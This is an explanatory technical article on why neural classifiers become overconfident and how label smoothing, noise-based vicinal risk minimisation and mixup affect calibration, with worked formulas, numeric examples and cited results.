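# How mixup softens a classifier's confidence: soft labels, vicinal risk minimisation and predictions far from the training data

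## Why classifiers become overconfident

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "lorry" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which return a probability for every class. The highest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. A hospital might let software read a scan on its own when the confidence exceeds 0.95 and call a doctor otherwise. That rule is safe only if answers with confidence 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. Many networks are overconfident, meaning that they are right less often than their confidence implies.

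Classifiers become overconfident partly because of how researchers train them, so changing the training can reduce the problem. Mixup, for example, trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of images and averages their labels in the same proportions. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) reported that mixup makes confidence a more reliable guide to accuracy on ordinary test images and lowers confidence on inputs unlike anything in the training set.

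### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and lorry, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them cancels out. The top probability approaches 1 as the gap between the top logit and the rest widens, but never reaches it, because exp(z) is positive for every finite logit z and so every class keeps some probability.

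Training also needs a target. The usual one is a hard label, which puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all the others. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy between the target y and the prediction p:

L = −(y_1 log p_1 + … + y_K log p_K)

With a hard label, every term of the loss but one is zero, which leaves L = −log p_c, where c is the correct class. If the picture does show a cat, the loss in the example is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. Multiplying all three logits by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.993 and reduces the loss to 0.007. The loss is about sixty times smaller, but the classifier is no more accurate, because it predicted "cat" before the change too.

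When each label puts all its probability on one class, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, keeps pushing a classifier toward higher confidence. It changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and y_k is the probability the label gives it. For the correct class c this is p_c − 1, which is always negative, so a training step raises that logit. For every other class it is p_k, which is always positive, so the step lowers that logit. The derivatives reach zero only when p_c equals 1, which would require an infinite gap between the logits. A soft label spreads some probability over other classes, so if the target for the correct class is 0.9, the derivative for its logit reaches zero when the prediction reaches 0.9. Label smoothing,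 an older method than mixup, uses this effect directly.

Cross-entropy is still a reasonable loss in principle, because its expected value is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). If a training set held ten copies of one blurred picture, seven labelled "cat" and three labelled "dog", the upward and downward pushes on the probability of "cat" would balance at 0.7. Real training sets seldom contain such disagreements. Each picture usually appears once with one label, and a large network can fit every label perfectly.

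A training set is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example in it right. On such a set, finite weights can bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as one likes, but never exactly to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights of a linear classifier trained on such a set keep growing, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, while their direction converges. Once the direction has nearly converged, further training mostly multiplies the logits by an ever larger factor. The same factor applies to new inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong, so its mistakes become more confident too.

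Soudry and colleagues illustrated the effect with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the error on held-out validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. Their theorem covers linear classifiers and some special cases of deeper networks, so it does not imply this result. They are not concerned by the rising loss because accuracy kept improving. That is reasonable if only the predicted classes matter, but for someone who acts on the probabilities, the model is worse at epoch 4,000 than at epoch 50.

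In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a linear two-class model with noisy labels and more parameters than examples. They prove that the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow if gradient descent stops at the right moment, but that a constant error remains, however much data there is, if it runs to convergence. The right moment depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem explains the error but doesn't show how to prevent it in practice.

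### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other level. The standard measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

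ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Take 100 predictions and three bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.00 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.12. Because the formula uses the absolute size of each gap, a network whose accuracy exceeded its confidence by the same amounts would also score 0.12. A method that softens confidence can therefore overshoot, making the network underconfident and leaving the ECE as high as before. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Wang (2023), in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*, warns that binning loses detail and biases the measure. Some researchers prefer bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

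A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each a probability of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help distinguish one class from the other.

Predictive entropy is a related quantity that depends on all the probabilities, not just the highest. It is H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. The probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Multiplying the logits by five reduces the entropy to 0.04.

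Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by dividing all of a trained network's logits by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. It would remove overconfidence entirely if the only cause were logits that are too large by a common factor. A temperature of 5, for example, turns the logits 10, 5 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26%. However, the method uses the same T for every input and chooses it on data from the same source as the training data.

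### How well calibrated networks are

Thulasidasan and colleagues tracked a 16-layer network, VGG-16, as it trained on CIFAR-100. It was underconfident at first, but its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off, and it ended up overconfident. Guo and colleagues had seen something similar in a 110-layer ResNet on the same data. Late in training, its test loss got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. An old five-layer network, by contrast, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to larger networks and weaker regularisation, the constraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

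Later architectures show the same pattern. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) at epoch 60. After that, accuracy improved only slightly while the ECE climbed. They also split the images into two groups by the network's confidence at epoch 60. By the end of ordinary training, the network was nearly as confident about the images it had been unsure of as about the easy ones. The language model Llama3-8B behaved the same way when they fine-tuned it with cross-entropy to answer multiple-choice science questions, finishing with an accuracy of 81% and an ECE of 17%.

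Not all current classifiers are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand classes, and found the newer ones underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The newer models combine huge pretraining sets with heavy regularisation, so the comparison cannot show which of these made them underconfident.

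A calibration fix that works on ordinary data may not work on other data. Hekler and colleagues also tested the models under covariate shift, a change in the inputs, such as blur or noise, that leaves the right label unchanged. Accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the newer models became less underconfident and better calibrated. For one of them, EVA, temperature scaling then worsened calibration, raising the ECE by 0.034 at the strongest level of corruption.

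Large language models can also state a confidence in words or numbers. That figure is part of the text they write and need not match any softmax probability, so it bears only indirectly on the mechanism above. Results from 2026 are mixed:

- ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, matched a human volunteer on the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome. Five did worse than random guessing with an honest confidence of 25%.
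- On the task of spotting AI-generated portraits, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models from June overstated their accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points, while the July model GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.1.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. On the 87 that survived an audit it gave an average probability of 0.617 and solved nine, about 10%. Since the model picked the problems, the test favoured those it was too hopeful about.

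The causes here may differ too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites an account in which training that imitates example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training on rewards produces overconfidence. The Llama3-8B result fits that account poorly, because that model was trained with plain cross-entropy on example answers.

### Three ways to be away from the training data

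Overconfidence is more dangerous on inputs that differ from the training data, because the network has the least information about them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates how a model should behave on such inputs. A model learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Outside that range it cannot predict the curve, so its uncertainty widens. It is obvious where the training data end on a line, but for images, "away from the training data" can mean at least three things.

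An input may lie between training points. For example, the average of a training image of a cat and one of a lorry lies on the straight line between them, but it looks like a double exposure, and probably nothing in the training set resembles it.

The convex hull of the training inputs x_1, …, x_n is the set of all their weighted averages a_1 x_1 + … + a_n x_n, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In many dimensions, it is a poor border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images do lie outside, though much closer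 to the hull than random points do. Since the network classifies such images without trouble, an input's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it lies outside.

An input may also be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a class the network never saw, or pure noise. The network must still choose one of its own classes, and every choice is wrong, so comparing confidence with accuracy is of little use. Instead, the network should have low confidence, or high predictive entropy, and most importantly these values should differ clearly from those on ordinary inputs. The categories overlap, because a noise image comes from another source and also lies far outside the hull.

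Thulasidasan and colleagues concluded in 2019 that mixup's averaged inputs and softened labels reduce "over-confidence in regions away from the training data". Their main evidence comes from tests on photographs of unseen classes and on random noise, and they note that it covers only two datasets and one architecture. They also point out that every image mixup creates lies inside the convex hull of the training images. Mixup therefore trains the network directly on points between those images, and its loss does not constrain the outputs anywhere else. Lower confidence outside the hull or on unseen classes would have to come from the way the network extrapolates. The effects between training images, outside their hull and on unseen classes therefore need to be tested separately. Any gain also has to be weighed against calibration on ordinary test images, where a network trained with mixup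 may be underconfident.

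## Label smoothing: soft targets at the training points

Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a soft label that keeps a little probability on every class. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) to make an image classifier less confident. They worried that a network that learns to put full probability on every training label may do badly on new images. They also worried that hard labels encourage large gaps between logits, which make the network slow to adapt because the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit always lies between −1 and 1. On ImageNet, label smoothing reduced their network's error from 23.1% to 22.8%.

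### The formula and the best logit gap

Label smoothing moves a fraction ε of each label's probability to a fixed distribution u over the classes. If y is the hard label, the new target is

q_k = (1 − ε) y_k + ε u_k

The distribution u is usually uniform, with u_k = 1/K for K classes. The correct class c then has a target of 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other class has ε/K. With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine.

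As with any soft label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities p_c / p_j is exp(z_c − z_j). The best gap between the correct logit and any other is therefore

z_c − z_j = log(q_c / q_j) = log(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε)

For 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5. The loss is 0.50 at that gap and rises to 0.90 at a gap of 10. Over the same range the hard-label loss falls from 0.09 to 0.0004, and it reaches its minimum only in the limit of an infinite gap. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the same ε, the best gap for the smoothed loss is about 9.1, because each wrong class has a target of only 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

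With a finite best gap, a linear classifier's weights no longer have to grow without limit, as they do in the result of Soudry and colleagues. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, study a linear two-class model whose loss includes a penalty on the logits, such as label smoothing. Every example then has the same finite best logit. The model usually cannot reach it on all examples at once, so the best weights cluster the logits around it as tightly as possible. If the data are Gaussian, the form and strength of the penalty affect the length of these weights but not their direction. In simulations with a squared-logit penalty on non-Gaussian data, the direction still changed little once the penalty was above zero, while the length changed a lot. For models like these, ε mainly sets how confident the classifier is and has little effect on which class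 it picks.

### A soft label as an average of hard labels

Cross-entropy is linear in the target. For a fixed prediction p, the loss −Σ_k q_k log p_k is an average of the losses for the K possible hard labels, weighted by q_k. If a training program instead drew a new hard label each time it used an image, choosing class k with probability q_k, the expected loss would equal the loss for the soft label q. The expected derivative with respect to each logit would also be the same, because the derivative for logit k is p_k − q_k, which is linear in q_k.

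Szegedy and colleagues describe the smoothed label as the result of starting with the correct label and, with probability ε, replacing it with a class drawn at random from a distribution u. With 10 classes, a uniform u and ε = 0.1, a cat photo that the network sees 100 times would be labelled "cat" about 91 times and given each other label about once.

The random labels make individual training steps noisier, however. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tried both versions on a language model that predicts the next word. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, was 77.7 with random labels and 76.6 with smoothed labels (lower is better).

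Linearity also splits the smoothed loss into (1 − ε) times the ordinary hard-label loss plus ε times the cross-entropy between u and the prediction. With a uniform u, the second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, so it always pulls the prediction toward uniform. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) uses this split to argue that label smoothing can counter overconfidence in language models.

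### The confidence penalty

Pereyra and colleagues also tested a more direct method, the confidence penalty, which keeps the hard label and rewards predictive entropy:

L = −log p_c − β H(p)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from constants, label smoothing adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(u‖p), which measures how far p is from the uniform distribution u, while the confidence penalty adds D(p‖u), the same measure with the two distributions swapped.

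Label smoothing and the confidence penalty differ most for classes to which the network assigns almost no probability. Label smoothing uses D(u‖p), which grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, while the confidence penalty uses D(p‖u), which never exceeds log K. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a photo of a BMW, for which a good network might assign 10⁻³ to "Audi" and 10⁻⁹ to "carrot". With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the derivative for the "carrot" logit under label smoothing is about −0.01, so training keeps raising it toward the "Audi" logit. Under the confidence penalty with β = 0.1, the derivative is only about −10⁻⁹. Both losses are lowest when all the wrong classes are equally likely, but the confidence penalty pushes the network there much more weakly. It also allows a larger gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones, which at the minimum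 is 1/(β p_c), or about 10 for β = 0.1.

Neither label smoothing nor the confidence penalty was better on every task. On CIFAR-10, the error was 7.04% with dropout alone (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), 6.89% with dropout and label smoothing, and 6.77% with dropout and the confidence penalty. The penalty also did better on the language model, with a perplexity of 74.7. Label smoothing did better on the TIMIT speech recordings, with an error of 21.6% against 22.0% for the penalty. These scores provide little information about calibration.

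### Effects on calibration

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of networks trained with hard labels, with and without temperature scaling, and of networks trained with label smoothing.

| Task and network | Hard labels | Hard labels, temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
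| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed much of the error on all three tasks, though temperature scaling removed slightly more each time. The difference was largest on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues did not tune ε extensively.

The improvement depends on the network already being overconfident. If π_k is the true probability of class k for some input and K is the number of classes, the prediction with the lowest expected smoothed loss is (1 − ε)π_k + ε/K. With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.64 and a probability of 1 becomes 0.91. A network that learned this target perfectly would be underconfident. Label smoothing therefore improves calibration when it offsets overconfidence of similar size, and it can make the network underconfident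 when there is less to offset. The translation results are consistent with this. The network trained with smoothing had a lower ECE than the one trained with hard labels, but its cross-entropy on held-out text was higher, and remained higher at every temperature Müller and colleagues applied to either network.

Label smoothing can also improve calibration under covariate shift. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, tested a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The ECE was 0.260 with hard labels and 0.158 with label smoothing, at nearly the same error rate of about 36%.

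### What the logits lose

Label smoothing trains a network to treat all wrong classes alike, because the best gap between the correct class's logit and a wrong class's logit is the same for every wrong class. Müller and colleagues studied the effect on the network's next-to-last layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers. The network compares this list with a template for each class, and a closer match gives a higher logit. With hard labels, the images of a class formed a broad cluster, and some lay closer to a particular other class than the rest did. With label smoothing, the clusters were much tighter and nearly the same distance from one another.

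To measure this loss of information, Müller and colleagues took 600 training images from two classes and estimated how much information the difference between the two logits gives about which image the network received. The largest possible value is log 600, about 6.4. Late in training with label smoothing, the estimate was only slightly above log 2, or 0.69, the value expected if the logits identified only the image's class.

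This loss can make other networks less accurate. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns from the probabilities a larger "teacher" outputs. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout and hard labels had an error of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. With label smoothing in place of dropout, the teacher improved to 0.59% but the student worsened to 0.91%. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes that this holds in general. It reports many inconsistencies in practice and concludes that smoothing the teacher usually does more good than harm. Zhou and colleagues found a related problem when they reused ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 by training only a new final layer. Accuracy was 81.4% for the network first trained with hard labels and 74.6% for the one trained with label smoothing.

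### Catching the network's own mistakes

Calibration concerns averages over many predictions. A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a doctor also needs the classifier to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and label smoothing makes this separation worse. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) examined how well confidence separates a network's mistakes from its correct answers. The 2024 paper found that many popular calibration methods hinder this separation more than they help it.

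Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in ε to isolate the effect of label smoothing. They used two architectures on ImageNet and a third that labels every pixel in street scenes. In every case, smoothing made it harder to reject mistakes, and larger ε made this worse. To keep the error on accepted ImageNet predictions at 1%, a user would have to reject almost every prediction from the networks trained with label smoothing.

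Label smoothing did more damage on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photos with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence. Of these 9,088 predictions, 168 were wrong with hard labels, 470 with ε = 0.1 and 905 with ε = 0.3. Most of the additional errors were on sketches. Label smoothing lowers confidence overall, but these networks were relatively more confident about images they were more likely to misclassify.

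Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing the derivatives of the two losses. Label smoothing adds ε(π − 1/K) to the hard-label derivative for the highest logit, where π is the true probability that the predicted class is correct. With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, this extra downward push on the logit is 0.09 for a prediction that is certainly right and 0.03 for one that has a 40% chance of being right. Label smoothing thus lowers the top logit most when the prediction is most likely to be right. The analysis covers training, but the networks' test predictions are consistent with it. Among test predictions with the same confidence, the wrong ones had higher top logits.

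That pattern suggests dividing the logits by their norm and using the largest result in place of the confidence, which ranks predictions with large logits as less certain. This recovered most of what smoothing had lost but made little difference to networks trained with hard labels.

Zhou and colleagues trace a similar problem to the loss. Label smoothing adds ε(z_c − z̄) to the hard-label loss, where z_c is the correct class's logit and z̄ is the average logit. This term lowers the correct logit even when a wrong one is already higher. Suppose a picture shows a dog, and the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". The term lowers "dog" and raises "cat". They call this error amplification, which is a little strong, since the total loss still corrects the mistake, only more weakly. With ε = 0.1, its derivative with respect to the "dog" logit is −0.69 instead of −0.76. Their alternative,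 MaxSup, penalises the highest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 74.2% accuracy with hard labels, 75.9% with label smoothing and 76.1% with MaxSup, so most of the gain came from smoothing.

### One ε for every example

*FedLAS* (2026) argues that ordinary label smoothing applies the same rule everywhere and addresses only overconfidence. It adjusts the amount of smoothing, ε, for each example, using the size of the network's internal activations as a sign of its confidence, and reports better accuracy and calibration.

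*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also sets ε separately for each example, but its purpose is to reject images of classes that the network has never seen. It smooths strongly when an example stands out clearly from competing classes and weakly when it lies close to one. If soft labels were meant to express doubt, one would do the opposite. The method shapes the network's internal representation, and a final classifier then trains on hard labels. It generally improved accuracy and the rejection of unseen classes, by up to 4.7%. Because the final classifier uses hard labels, these gains are evidence about representations more than about softer predictions.

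Even with a separate ε for each example, label smoothing changes the labels and, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, leaves the inputs unchanged. In vicinal risk minimisation terms, the neighbourhood of each training example contains only its own input, so the loss places no direct constraint on predictions at other inputs.

In a one-dimensional problem with a cat at x = −1, a lorry at x = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two-class targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and the best logit gap is log 19, or 2.94. One classifier might make the gap in favour of "lorry" 2.94x. Its confidence falls to 0.5 halfway between the two points and rises to over 0.999 at x = 3, well outside the training data. Another might keep the gap at −2.94 for every negative x and 2.94 for every positive x, so its confidence is 0.95 at every x except 0. Both have the lowest possible loss, so label smoothing favours neither. Mixup, which can be rewritten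 as label smoothing plus noise, does distinguish between them, because it also trains on points between the cat and the lorry.

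## Vicinal risk minimisation: training on neighbourhoods

Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM) trains on a neighbourhood of each example, so the loss can also depend on predictions at inputs outside the training set. Ordinary training and label smoothing do not constrain those predictions. Mixup is one way to define the neighbourhood.

### From point masses to neighbourhoods

A classifier f should have a low loss on new examples. If examples (x, y) come from a distribution P and ℓ is the loss, the ideal training procedure would minimise the expected risk:

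R(f) = ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) dP(x, y)

Nobody knows P for photographs, so researchers replace it with an estimate based on the n training examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, puts a point mass of probability 1/n on each example and no probability anywhere else. The integral then becomes the average training loss:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

This estimate gives zero probability to the regions between training inputs (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Dark Knowledge*). A classical result guarantees that ERM converges if the model does not grow with the training set. But modern networks do grow with it, as Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup*, the paper that introduced the method. One network for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had a million parameters, and one for the million ImageNet images had a hundred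 million. A network that large can minimise R_emp by memorising the examples.

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, developed an idea that Vapnik had briefly introduced a year earlier. They replace the point mass at each input x_i with a vicinal distribution P_{x_i}, which spreads the probability over nearby inputs. The label stays the same. The vicinal risk is

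R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σ_i ∫ ℓ(f(x), y_i) dP_{x_i}(x)

A training program can draw a new x from P_{x_i} each time it uses example i. If every vicinal distribution P_{x_i} shrinks to the point x_i, the vicinal risk becomes the empirical risk.

Chapelle and colleagues argue that how well VRM works depends on how closely the neighbourhoods approximate P and how flexible the model is. A simple model can do well with a poor approximation, as often happens with ERM. If the approximation is good enough, the model can be as flexible as one likes.

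### Gaussian neighbourhoods and ridge regression

The most obvious neighbourhood is a Gaussian centred on x_i with standard deviation σ in every direction. Suppose the model is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and the loss is the squared error. A noisy input is x_i + e, where e has mean zero, so the error is (w·x_i + b − y_i) + w·e. Squaring it and averaging over the noise gives

E[(w·x_i + b − y_i + w·e)²] = (w·x_i + b − y_i)² + σ²‖w‖²

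The cross term disappears because e averages to zero, and the last term is the variance of w·e. Averaging over the training examples gives

R_vic(f) = R_emp(f) + σ²‖w‖²

This is the loss function of ridge regression, a method from 1970 that penalises large weights. If the training data are y = −1 at x = −1 and y = 1 at x = 1, the best slope is 1 without noise and 1/(1 + σ²) with noise. Noise with σ = 0.5 reduces the slope to 0.8.

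Bishop had already found a similar result for neural networks in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). With squared error, adding a little noise to the inputs has the same effect as penalising the squared slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The result also assumes a large dataset and a flexible network.

Gaussian noise keeps the logit gap finite in a classifier trained with cross-entropy, whereas training on hard labels without noise drives it towards infinity. Suppose the cat at x = −1 and the lorry at x = 1 each become a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The vicinal risk is lowest when the predicted probability of "lorry" at each x equals the share of lorries among the noisy examples there. The ratio of the lorry density to the cat density is exp(2x/σ²), so the best logit gap in favour of "lorry" is 2x/σ². The confidence at the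 lorry itself is then 0.88 with σ = 1 and 0.9997 with σ = 0.5. But the gap still grows with distance from the boundary, so with σ = 1 the confidence at x = 3 is 0.998, although the nearest training example is two units away.

### Other methods as special cases

If the model can be any function, VRM with Gaussian neighbourhoods gives the Parzen window classifier, an older method that estimates the density of each class by placing a small Gaussian on every example. Chapelle and colleagues also show that adding shifted or rotated copies of images to a training set is a form of VRM, with neighbourhoods stretched in the directions that should not affect the label. Tangent-Prop, which penalises a model for changing its output in those directions, is the version with infinitesimally small shifts.

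For a linear classifier, smoothing the data with a Gaussian has the same effect as smoothing the loss with it, which turns a loss that counts mistakes into an S-shaped curve. The result is nearly a logistic classifier (the linear model with softmax for two classes) whose weights have a fixed length of 1/σ. A wider neighbourhood (a larger σ) therefore gives shorter weights and a more gradual change from one class to the other.

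As σ approaches zero on linearly separable data, the boundary approaches that of a support vector machine (SVM), which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Setting σ to zero gives ERM, under which all boundaries that separate the data are equally good. Chapelle and colleagues add that a logistic classifier can approximate the SVM if its weights start small and grow slowly under gradient descent, and that stopping early is similar to choosing σ. This fits the later results on gradient descent, in which weights grow without limit and early stopping keeps the probabilities from becoming too extreme.

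Chapelle and colleagues measured error rates on small training sets. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient, they trained linear classifiers on 10 to 80 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. With 10 examples, the best SVM had an error of 11.1%, VRM with one σ for all examples 10.8%, and VRM with adaptive widths (a wider Gaussian around isolated examples) 9.6%. With 80 examples, the errors were 4.0%, 3.9% and 3.7%. They also trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 1s from other digits using 500 examples, and the error fell from 3.34% for a hard-margin SVM to 2.54% for VRM with adaptive widths. They call the results preliminary and did not measure calibration.

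### Noise, label smoothing and mixup in one notation

The original vicinal risk moves only the input. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues use a more general form, in which the vicinal distribution ν can also move the label:

P_ν(x̃, ỹ) = (1/n) Σ_i ν(x̃, ỹ | x_i, y_i)

Here x̃ and ỹ are the input and target that the network trains on. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, note that data augmentation, label smoothing and mixup all fit this framework. With δ for a point mass, the vicinal distributions are:

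- Gaussian noise: ν = N(x̃; x_i, σ²I) · δ(ỹ = y_i)
- Label smoothing: ν = δ(x̃ = x_i) · δ(ỹ = (1 − ε)y_i + εu)
- Mixup: ν = (1/n) Σ_j E_λ[δ(x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j) · δ(ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j)]

Gaussian noise changes the input and keeps the label, while label smoothing changes the label and keeps the input. Mixup changes both, using the same mixing weight λ to set the position of the input and the proportions of the target. The neighbourhood of x_i consists of the straight lines from x_i to every other training input. All three methods reduce to ERM as their strength (σ, ε or α) goes to zero.

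For any vicinal distribution, cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction at each input equals the average target of the examples that land there. In the cat and lorry example, that gives the following best probabilities of "lorry":

| Vicinal distribution | Halfway from boundary to lorry (x = 0.5) | At the lorry (x = 1) | Beyond it (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
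| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | no constraint | 0.95 | no constraint |
| Mixup, any α | 0.75 | 1 | no constraint |

Mixup gives a soft target between the two examples but a hard one at the lorry itself, because only a lorry mixed with a lorry can produce that input. These targets are the best predictions for a classifier that can represent any function. A real network uses the same weights at every input, so its predictions at the training points also depend on what it learned between them.

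### What VRM leaves unexplained

VRM describes the distribution on which a network trains but does not determine which one to choose. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues note that choosing one takes human knowledge, for example that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Chapelle and colleagues wrote that they lacked a full theoretical understanding of VRM.

Training on a neighbourhood does not necessarily lower confidence. A network trained on photographs and their mirror images, with hard labels, can fit all of them perfectly, so the optimal logit gap is still infinite. Softer predictions are optimal only if the neighbourhood changes the labels or overlaps with a neighbourhood of another class.

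In high dimensions, Gaussian neighbourhoods barely overlap. With only two training examples, a distance d apart, the best logit gap at either of them is d²/(2σ²). If two CIFAR-10 images typically differ by 0.2 in each of their 3,072 values and the noise has σ = 0.1, the best gap is about 6,100, which gives a predicted probability of almost exactly 1. The noise that softened the one-dimensional classifier therefore places almost no limit on the confidence of a flexible image classifier.

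Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, even found that noise can encourage confidence. For a two-class logistic classifier that gives example i a probability p_i, Gaussian noise adds approximately this penalty to the total loss:

(σ²/2) ‖w‖² Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)

The factor ‖w‖² favours small weights, which lower confidence. But p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only about 0.01 at 0.99, so the penalty also favours confident predictions. The formula is an approximation, and Wager and colleagues found that it underestimates the true penalty for very confident predictions. In the cat and lorry example, the approximate penalty falls to zero as the weight grows, although the exact calculation gives a finite best weight of 2/σ². The net effect on confidence depends on the data and on σ.

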